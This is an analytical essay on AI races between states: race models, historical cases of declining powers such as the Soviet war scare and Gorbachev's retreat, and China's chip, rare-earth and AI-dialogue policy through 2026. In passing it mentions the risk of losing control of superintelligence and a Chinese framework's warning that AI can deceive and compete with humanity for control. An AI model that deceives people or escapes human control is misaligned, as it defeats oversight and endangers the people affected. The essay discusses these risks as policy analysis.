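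The two models give different results because a state gains different things by catching up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it learns how to deploy the technology more safely. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, precautions reduce performance by the same amount at every level of capability, and dropping them helps most in a close race. AI could resemble either model. A laboratory that catches up through its own research probably learns a good deal about how its systems fail, but one that copies a rival's system may not.

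Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases, including the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind. It tested its first long-range missile in 1958 and had built 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. They argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had honestly disclosed its capabilities. The example is better evidence of extra effort than of recklessness, because building more missiles does not mean building them less safely.

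Nuclear proliferation better supports the idea that being far behind discourages states from racing. Argentina and Brazil had much of the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and stayed out of the race. North Korea was also far behind and built them anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its greater enmity. However, North Korea didn't need to overtake anyone, because a few bombs were enough to deter an attack. A gamble can therefore be worth taking for a state that wants only a deterrent, even if it is too far behind to win.

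In the basic version of this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger, both states took fewer precautions, because each got less of the benefit of its own care. Total risk rose in every case they examined.

### If defeat seems as bad as disaster

The prediction that distant laggards hold back depends heavily on disaster being worse than defeat. In the simplified version above, we can calculate the largest disaster risk a laggard would accept for a given chance of winning.

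| Chance of winning | e = 0.6 | e = 0.9 | e = 0.99 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | 27% | Any risk | Any risk |
| 1% | 1.5% | 9% | 99% | Any risk |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.9% | 9.9% | Any risk |

If defeat is exactly as bad as disaster, any chance of winning justifies any risk, however far behind the laggard is. In the formulas from Emery-Xu and colleagues, too, the laggard takes no precautions at any distance when e equals 1. Even a small difference in e can greatly change how much risk the laggard accepts. With one chance in a hundred of winning, it accepts a 9 percent risk of disaster when e is 0.9 and almost any risk when e is 0.99.

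Japan in 1941 was close to this extreme, because its leaders saw both submission and a lost war as national ruin. A ruler who expects defeat to end in death or prison may see the choice the same way, even if the country would recover. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Officials could do so without misjudging the odds if they were hostile enough to their rival and had even a small chance of winning.

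Leaders may also treat defeat as worse than it is compared with an AI disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes domination by a stronger rival as an immediate danger and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend) as a prospective one. A government that gives less weight to distant or uncertain harms would act as if e were higher.

On the other hand, a laggard with a secure nuclear deterrent has reason to think it could survive coming second. Its e might be well below 0.9, and the models then predict caution even when the gap is small. Whether advanced AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent therefore matters for this argument as well as for the theory of preventive war. If leaders believe it could, a wider gap may raise e while lowering the chance of winning, and the two effects would work against each other.

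### Who can cause the disaster

In some newer models, a disaster can do far more harm than victory does good, which ought to make laggards more careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins it has a 15 percent chance of losing control. The paper's formulas give the results below for a winner-takes-all race in which the stronger state usually wins and the leader has paused.

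| Capability gap | Laggard's chance of winning if it pauses | Laggard's chance of winning if it races | Chance that its racing ends in disaster | Cost of disaster at which it would pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 18% | 3% | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% | 4.2 |

The last column gives the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of a safe victory. Two equal states would both be willing to pause if the harm were more than 1.6 times the value of victory. A distant laggard would keep racing until the harm reached about four times that value. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less so. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when a cautious leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

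In this model the laggard's willingness to take risks rises with the gap and never falls back. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance that the laggard's haste does harm shrinks along with its chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a hasty attempt carries the same disaster risk even when it has almost no chance of winning.

Each assumption fits a different danger. An untested AI weapon could start an accidental war even if it gave its owner no chance of lasting superiority, so a distant laggard has good reason not to deploy it. Only a state that has built superintelligence can lose control of it, so a distant laggard might neglect that risk for years. The neglect would add little danger while the state stayed far behind, but it could become very dangerous if the state later caught up through theft or a breakthrough and kept neglecting the risk.

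Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that when two equal states are both close to deploying AGI, making the potential disaster ten times worse would not delay deployment at all. Each state expects its rival to deploy a system as dangerous as its own, so waiting offers no protection. The expected loss from a disaster is therefore the same whether a state goes first or second, and doesn't affect its decision.

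This result doesn't carry over directly to a laggard, because the costs cancel only if the other state is about to deploy something equally dangerous. Tan also finds that a state that thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which grows with the size of the disaster. The same calculation implies that a laggard that trusted the leader's precautions more than its own would have a reason to wait. It would lose that reason if the leader visibly cut corners.

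### Races without a fixed finish line

In most of these models, one success settles the contest for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. It models two AI firms that earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

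If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, there is also a stable outcome in which the leader may slow down to let safety research and the laggard catch up, while the laggard always races, however far behind it is. The laggard's racing adds no danger, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. If the gap starts small, the leader can slow down until the laggard draws level, and both then advance no faster than safety research allows.

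This cooperation is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. If new models stay secret for some time before release, a firm that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of risk, cooperation survives only if this delay is short enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that openness usually helps, though in their model it can do harm in a close and decisive race.

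A race could also end when one side gets far enough ahead, rather than when someone deploys a particular technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, models how many months of lead would make a breakout decisive. Stafford and colleagues expect that in a contest that ends when the laggard gives up, corner-cutting would be greatest around the point where the laggard is about to quit. Each extra month of lag would then bring the laggard closer to defeat, and it would have the most reason to gamble just before the gap became too wide to close.

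## The argument that states falling behind usually cut their losses

Since 1870, most great powers that lost ground to their rivals have retrenched, cutting their commitments to match their reduced power. If governments that fall behind in AI do the same, a wider gap could make the leader's rivals less aggressive.

The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent have made this case in the most detail, first in the article *Graceful Decline?* (2011) and then in the book *Twilight of the Titans* (2018). They had American decline in mind, but their argument applies to any great power losing rank.

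### Why a declining state retrenches

A declining state has a smaller share of the world's resources but the same commitments. MacDonald and Parent compare these commitments to cheques, which are worth something only if there is money in the account. A state that gives up its less important commitments can defend the rest and put the savings into its economy.

They think war is a poor alternative. A shallow decline is not threatening enough to justify war, and a deep one usually has domestic causes that winning a war would not fix. Hostile moves can also alienate allies and provoke the stronger rival. If the declining state waits, the gap may stop widening because the rival may run into trouble too, since fast growth strains its society and makes costly foreign commitments more tempting.

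An invented example shows how this hope of recovery affects the choice. Suppose second place is worth 30, parity 60 and disaster 0. A state that retrenches has a 40 percent chance of climbing back to parity and otherwise stays second, so retrenching is worth 42 on average. A gamble that ends in either parity or disaster would need more than a 70 percent chance of success to beat that. If recovery were impossible, retrenching would be worth only 30, and the gamble would be better with any chance of success above 50 percent.

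Ma (2020), in *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese review of the book, lists four conditions that make retrenchment easier:

- The state ranks below the top. Dominant powers and their main challengers tend to hide their decline and put off acting.
- It has allies that can take over some of its burdens.
- It can leave one region without weakening its position in others.
- It has little fear of invasion.

A nuclear-armed state that was behind in AI would meet the last condition, unless it thought AI could neutralize its deterrent. If it were competing for first place, it would not meet the first condition, so the theory itself suggests that it would retrench late and reluctantly.

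### The record since 1870

MacDonald and Parent count a great power as declining when it drops in the ranking of great powers by gross domestic product (GDP) and stays down for at least five years. Their 2011 study found 18 such cases. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to do so.

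The declining states also behaved more cautiously than other great powers.

| Behaviour | Declining great powers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in military personnel over five years | −0.8% | +2.1% (non-declining powers) |
| Change in military spending over five years | +2.2% | +8.4% (non-declining powers) |
| New alliance agreements over five years | 3.6 (large declines only) | 1.75 (average great power) |
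| Likelihood of starting a dispute with another state | 26% lower | Average great power |

Declining states showed restraint in military spending, but the average one still spent more on its armed forces at the end of the five years than at the beginning.

Six of the 15 retrenching states regained their former rank, while none of the other three did. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that retrenchment works. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the 18 states, there would have been a 27 percent chance that all six went to retrenching states. States with milder problems may also find it easier to retrench and to recover.

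In one to four of the 18 cases (6 to 22 percent), war broke out around the time of the change in rank. MacDonald and Parent call this infrequent, and it contradicts the idea that declining states generally fight. But a 22 percent chance of war between two nuclear powers would be alarming.

For the 2018 book they revised the data to 16 cases involving nine powers. The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019) quotes the new tally, in which two states kept to the status quo, one expanded and the rest retrenched. The book also sorts declines by the share of the great powers' combined GDP that a state lost in the five years after its fall, counting losses below 2 percent as small and those above 4 percent as large.

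The cases of large decline are the least reassuring. The 2011 study found that the faster a state declines, the more drastically it retrenches. But Ma notes that Russia from 1903 and France from 1925, the book's two detailed cases of large decline, retrenched less than the theory predicts and suffered serious failures. Russia did not reform deeply enough at home, and France could not build alliances strong enough to contain Germany. Britain managed its two small declines, from 1872 and 1908, much better. An AI gap that opened suddenly would probably look more like the large declines.

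### Why other scholars expect war

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that declining powers have few good alternatives to force, because interest groups at home block tax rises and reforms, allies leave others to pay, and retrenchment signals weakness. He therefore thought leaders who had to choose between decline and war had mostly fought. Dale Copeland expects states to respond most harshly when they foresee a deep decline and an almost certain attack later.

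The two sides disagree partly because they count different cases. MacDonald and Parent look for a fall in rank that has already happened, while Copeland studies the fall that leaders expect. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, points out that the GDP measure leaves out Germany before 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength. The measure would also miss the falling oil stocks that alarmed Japan's leaders in 1941. Zelikow would rather collect the occasions when a country seriously debated its own decline. Ralston (2022), in *Make Us Great Again*, finds that such talk often arises independently of measured decline.

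Zelikow agrees with the main conclusion and expects that a larger set of cases would contain many more examples of successful retrenchment. The cases he adds are mixed. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958, China was presumably losing ground to the United States, yet it broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution weakened China again, it sought better relations with Washington. Mao Zedong was in charge both times, so a state's response to decline can change under the same leader.

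Other critics doubt that the cases resemble a contest for first place. Defense One (2018) argues that losing the top position matters far more than losing a lower rank. Castro, in *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?*, observes that only one of the original 18 cases involves a dominant power and that the others include West Germany in 1967. This objection is weaker for a state that is behind in AI and has never been in first place. But Castro also notes that a state may retreat from one region to concentrate on its main rival. Britain reduced its forces in the Americas in the early 1900s and then entered a naval race with Germany. A government that cut its foreign commitments to pay for AI would also be retrenching, but the leading state would have little reason to feel safer.

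The two sides also interpret the Soviet case differently. Ma describes the Soviet Union as one of two belligerent exceptions in the book's data, along with Britain in 1946, although neither started a preventive war. Cold War historians usually treat the same Soviet leaders as a famous example of retreat. The book dates the Soviet decline from 1987, but Soviet leaders had already been alarmed about falling behind for years.

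### The Soviet Union falls behind in computing

The nearest precedent is the Soviet Union, a superpower that fell behind in computing. In the late 1960s its government decided to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own designs further. This gave Soviet engineers access to a lot of Western software, but by the time a copy was in production, IBM was selling something better. Soviet spies stole Western chip designs, and the United States and its allies restricted exports of computers and chipmaking machines.

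Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, warned in a newspaper interview in May 1984 that accurate long-range weapons and new electronic control systems could make conventional arms almost as destructive as nuclear ones. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later recalled that Ogarkov had been more candid in a 1983 conversation, telling him that military power now depended on computers and that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution. Ogarkov had also wondered whether that was possible without a political revolution. Gelb published this account only in 1992, after the Soviet collapse had made Ogarkov's remarks look prophetic.

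Ogarkov was alarmed but not consistently reckless. He had argued against sending troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and he wanted to close the technology gap by spending more on new weapons, which would have raised Soviet effort without necessarily raising risk. The leadership removed him in September 1984, apparently in part because he wanted more money than it was willing to spend.

### The war scare of 1983

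In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officers abroad had to report details such as how many lights stayed on late in government offices. Some doubted the idea but sent alarming reports anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers considered 60 percent safe, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

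Several events in 1983 made the fear worse. In March, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. On 1 September a Soviet fighter destroyed a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a new Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not fully trust the system and correctly judged the alarm to be false. The United States was also about to station missiles in West Germany that Soviet planners thought could reach Moscow within minutes. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes how Ogarkov publicly compared the United States to Nazi Germany.

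From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. An intelligence advisory board reviewed the episode for the American president in 1990, and the National Security Archive (2015), a research group, later obtained its report. The board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". According to the National Security Archive, the board called the Soviet bloc's response "unparalleled in scale" and thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to strike first or to hit back. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* adds that Soviet alert levels returned to normal when the exercise ended.

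Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, and a 1984 CIA review played down the danger. The case gives some support to the worry that a state which feels itself weakening will mistake its rival's routine behaviour for preparation for an attack. The raised alert made an accidental war more likely even if nobody in Moscow wanted one, but the case does not show Soviet leaders choosing a long shot to avoid defeat.

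### Perimeter and the reply to missile defence

The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, the partly automated retaliation system often called the "dead hand". It tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service in early 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how it was meant to work:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
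3. If they find some, and contact with the high command is lost, authority to retaliate passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If these officers decide to launch, special rockets fly across the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership did not adopt it. The system gave leaders less reason to launch on a radar warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if Moscow were destroyed. In that respect it was a calming influence, though it can look like the reckless act of a state losing a technology race. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did nothing to deter the United States. Faulty sensors could also have left the decision to a few isolated officers.

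The Soviet response to SDI was a similar mixture, and its most important part was bargaining. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, denounced SDI as an attempt to disarm his country. But a group of Soviet scientists led by Yevgeny Velikhov concluded that decoys and extra warheads could defeat such a defence at far lower cost. The government prepared such countermeasures and also funded its own space weapons. In May 1987 it launched a large prototype, which fell into the Pacific.

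### Gorbachev's retreat

Mikhail Gorbachev did not retrench straight away after taking power in March 1985. His first economic programme, "acceleration", put more money into machinery and computing, and he gave the army more time to win in Afghanistan. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and four months later Gorbachev agreed to negotiate about medium-range missiles separately.

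Gorbachev gave up a good deal. Under the treaty he signed with Reagan in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and by February 1989 Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. He did not use force to keep communist governments in power in Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

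The retreat had some earlier roots. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, discusses the view that before Gorbachev, Soviet leaders had already capped the growth of military spending and, in 1980 and 1981, privately abandoned the doctrine that they would use force to keep allied states communist. Alarm was strongest in 1983 and retreat in 1988, but the same government could fear an American attack and quietly cut its commitments at the same time.

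### What changed between 1983 and 1987

The simplest explanation for the Soviet retreat is a new leader. Andropov had run the KGB for 15 years, while Gorbachev listened to advisers who wanted to end the rivalry with the West. English argues in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that materialist accounts neglect these "new thinkers". But Gorbachev tried to catch up before he retreated, so his arrival cannot be the whole explanation.

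Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, give the economy more weight, arguing that it put Soviet leaders under much greater pressure than earlier studies had assumed. Western companies increasingly shared research and production across borders, and the isolated Soviet bloc could not join in. Brooks and Wohlforth test their argument by looking at hard-line officials, who faced the same economic problems but resisted the new ideas. If even these officials saw a need to retreat, the decline probably produced the new ideas. The collapse of oil prices in 1986, which cut the country's main source of foreign currency, fits this account.

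But an economically weak state can still refuse to retreat peacefully. The Soviet Union could have kept its troops in Eastern Europe and accepted falling living standards, as North Korea has. Whether Soviet hard-liners had a workable alternative became a main point of dispute, and Brooks and Wohlforth returned to it in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*.

The reference point changed as well. Brezhnev's generation had worked for decades to reach military parity with the United States, and any American advance looked like a loss. From 1986 Gorbachev spoke of "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough forces to deter an attack. The Soviet Union already had that with its thousands of nuclear warheads, however far behind it was in computing. Prospect theory predicts less risk-taking after such a change. It is hard to know whether the new standard caused the retreat or helped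 Gorbachev to justify it.

American behaviour also made retreat less frightening. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Reagan privately wondered whether the Soviets were scared of the United States, and wanted to meet their leaders to find out. His secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to keep the Soviet Union well behind, but "not so far behind that they become desperate and dangerous", as quoted in The Federalist.

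The economy probably best explains why the Soviet Union had to give something up, and the lower reference point probably best explains why it could do so without feeling defenceless. One case is not enough to separate these causes confidently. But it does show that a retreat can follow several years of dangerous alarm, which a study starting in 1987 will miss.

### What retrenchment in AI could look like

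In *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers*, MacDonald and Parent (2021) list five options for a state in decline: expansion, bluffing, binding, retrenchment and appeasement. For a state that is behind in AI, bluffing could mean exaggerating what its models can do, and binding could mean seeking rules that also restrict the leader. A state that retrenched would give up the race for the most capable models and would then need a way to cope with being behind.

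Most countries already rely on the leader's models, which costs far less than competing, but the leader can withdraw access. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile and planned to buy an American one called Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt two years later, and Britain had to negotiate for a replacement. Britain got one, but it was a close ally, and a rival could not count on the same treatment.

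A state that has fallen behind could specialise by putting its money into factories, robots or cheap models, as many Chinese companies do. This is retrenchment only if the state stops competing to build the best models, because a state that does both is expanding its effort.

**Bargaining for access or limits.** A state that has fallen behind could accept inspections, or stop copying the leader's models, in return for chips. Gorbachev's missile treaty shows that the weaker side may accept unequal terms. But the commitment problem makes it hard to trade away a programme for the leader's promises, because the leader will be even stronger when it has to keep them.

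**Hedging with nuclear weapons.** A state that is behind in AI might protect its independence with harder-to-find submarines and mobile missiles for less than an AI programme would cost. This can reduce danger in one field while raising it in another. Russia's conventional forces shrank after the Soviet collapse, and in 1993 it dropped the Soviet pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Ma adds that leaders who feel safe behind a nuclear arsenal may be more willing to take risks.

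Retrenchment may also be temporary. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia pulled back in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and recovered so quickly that it alarmed Germany. Zelikow argues that this success made Russian ministers bolder in the crisis of 1914. A state that fell behind in AI and used a pause to fix its economy or its chip supply could return to the race.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

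The great powers in this research usually had years to adjust. MacDonald and Parent measured even the large declines by the loss of GDP share over five years. An intelligence explosion could shift power within months, which would leave no time to reform an economy or find new allies. If the leader's advantage also looked permanent, the laggard would lose the hope of recovery that makes patience worthwhile.

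A state that falls behind in AI may also not face the scarcity that the Soviet Union did. The Soviet economy was barely growing by the 1980s, so military spending came at the expense of something else. A laggard in AI may have a growing economy, rising budgets and better models every year, so it can afford to keep racing for a long time without having to choose between AI and its other commitments. Its leaders may also remember that the Soviet Union did not survive its own retreat, and conclude that giving ground is more dangerous than it looks.

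China shows why these findings are hard to apply. MacDonald and Parent class it as a great power from 1950 onwards and record no decline, because their measure is GDP. They expected the United States to decline next and to respond with restraint.

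## Whether China's leaders see themselves as losing

The arguments that a state falling behind in AI will turn reckless all depend on its leaders expecting a serious loss. Prospect theory applies only if they feel the loss, gambling for resurrection only if they would suffer it personally, and preventive action only if they see it coming while they can still act. Leaders who can tolerate second place have little reason to gamble under any of these theories.

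In China's case, the evidence comes from speeches, official documents and actions. Chinese leaders debate AI in private and choose their public words for an audience, so their actions are better evidence, especially those that require a sacrifice.

### What Chinese leaders have stated

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race began with this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2030 goal could serve as a reference point for China's leaders, but it is vague enough that the government could claim success by pointing to patents, robots or numbers of users.

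Xi Jinping has admitted that China is behind. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China had to "face up to the gap" and redouble its efforts, above all in advanced chips and basic software. Two years earlier he had accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

His public speeches on AI sound more confident. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that AI was a new engine of economic growth and should always remain under human control. He encouraged countries to share open-source AI, offered developing countries 5,000 training places, and asked his audience to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a reference to American chip controls. He did not mention an American lead. But a leader who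 privately expected defeat might well give the same speech to foreign delegates, so its tone is weak evidence of whether he thinks China is losing.

Officials were blunter in September 2026, in the week American AI executives were debating a slowdown. In an article reported by the Wall Street Journal (republished in Mint, 2026), Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also warned that it threatened party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the armed forces.

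The next day China's cyberspace regulator updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. The regulator had warned in the 2025 version that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. In the 2026 version it added that AI was increasingly able to act on people's behalf and to deceive. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

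These officials know that China is behind, and they think the United States is holding it back. But none of them described second place as national ruin, the way Japanese leaders did in 1941. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China's leaders may measure themselves against parity without being in the domain of losses, because they still consider parity a likely outcome.

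### Whether Beijing is in a different race

Some specialists doubt that Chinese leaders care much about the race that American companies describe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. His statement, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), describes a national effort from chips to applications. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, he argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* makes a similar argument.

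Official targets support Chan. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy, with targets of 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports figures, released before the Shanghai conference, that put adoption in major industries above 80 percent and the value of the AI industry above one trillion yuan in 2025. These figures may exaggerate China's progress, because adoption can mean anything from a small trial to a rebuilt factory, but they still give its leaders a measure by which they are winning.

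If adoption is the main goal, a wider gap between the best American and Chinese models would trouble Beijing only once it held back factories or the armed forces. But Beijing also seems to care about the most capable models. Mint reported that after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds software vulnerabilities by itself, alarmed Chinese officials pressed domestic companies to match it. The developer Z.AI claimed in August to have done so. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves.

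Chinese developers also have limited choice about where to compete. Chan attributes their priorities partly to government policy and partly to the constraints they face. A company that can't get enough chips to build the largest models has good reason to build efficient ones instead, and might return to the larger ones if it could get more chips. Chan's account probably describes official priorities well up to early 2026. The reaction to Mythos suggests those priorities can change quickly when an American model has an obvious military use.

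### Chip controls and the ways around them

On 7 October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, then sold China weaker versions, which the United States banned in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200.

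Chinese companies found several ways to keep training models, including using smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of the power usable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress made a similar estimate of 24 percent of all computing power by the end of 2026 and expected the share to keep rising.

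In November 2026, the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. The rule, summarised in Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies substantial computing power. The threshold is low, equal to about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk expects the rule to extend the American lead in computing power by around six months, but this depends heavily on enforcement. In its model, blocking each additional tenth of China's rented computing power delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028.

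The Chinese government has not tried to obtain every chip it can. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese companies seem to want American chips more than their government does. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, but American officials returned the applications without acting on them.

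This is some of the best evidence about how Beijing sees the contest, because slower progress in AI is a serious disadvantage. A government that expects the race to last for decades can accept weaker models now in return for an independent chip industry later, whereas one that expected it to end within a year or two would take every chip on offer. But Beijing may instead have expected rented and smuggled chips to make up the difference. The November rule will help to show which explanation is right, because an anxious government should become keener to buy H200s if renting gets harder.

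### Copying and open models

Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this accusation, but OpenAI has made similar ones against DeepSeek. Such copying breaks the American companies' terms and may be theft. But it is a poor example of a desperate gamble, because it is a cheap way to catch up and carries little risk of war.

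Many of the same developers give away their best models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. Free models attract users and programmers worldwide, and people can run them on their own machines, so a country that is short of chips doesn't have to serve every user itself. But anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

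### The rare-earth controls

China's restrictions on rare earth exports come closest to risk-taking. These metals go into magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines around 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them. American and European carmakers soon ran short of magnets.

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, China greatly expanded its own export controls. It added five more metals and claimed authority over foreign products that contained even 0.1 percent of certain Chinese rare earths by value. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses, would need case-by-case approval. Donald Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At a meeting in South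 Korea on 30 October, the two governments agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

China could expect this threat to work because it controlled something the United States could not quickly replace, and the threat did work. We could still call it a gamble, since a complete halt to trade would have badly hurt China's export-dependent economy. The timing also suggests confidence more than desperation. China escalated in the year that R1 made Chinese developers look closer to the frontier than ever, and it was reacting to tariffs and a blacklist rather than to a new American model.

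China has kept up some of this pressure. Rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. China's foreign ministry called the rule on rented chips that the United States issued that month "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

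Two days after these statements, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and took a softer line. He wanted the two countries to manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes.

### The AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that the first meeting was due by November. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global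 governance*.

Bessent described the aims on 10 November, before travelling to China. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump remained reluctant to accept new guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

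After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports more general wording from Xi, that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Neither Bessent's version nor Xi's includes a way for each country to check what the other's armed forces are doing.

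Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, thinks that before the incident channel can work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

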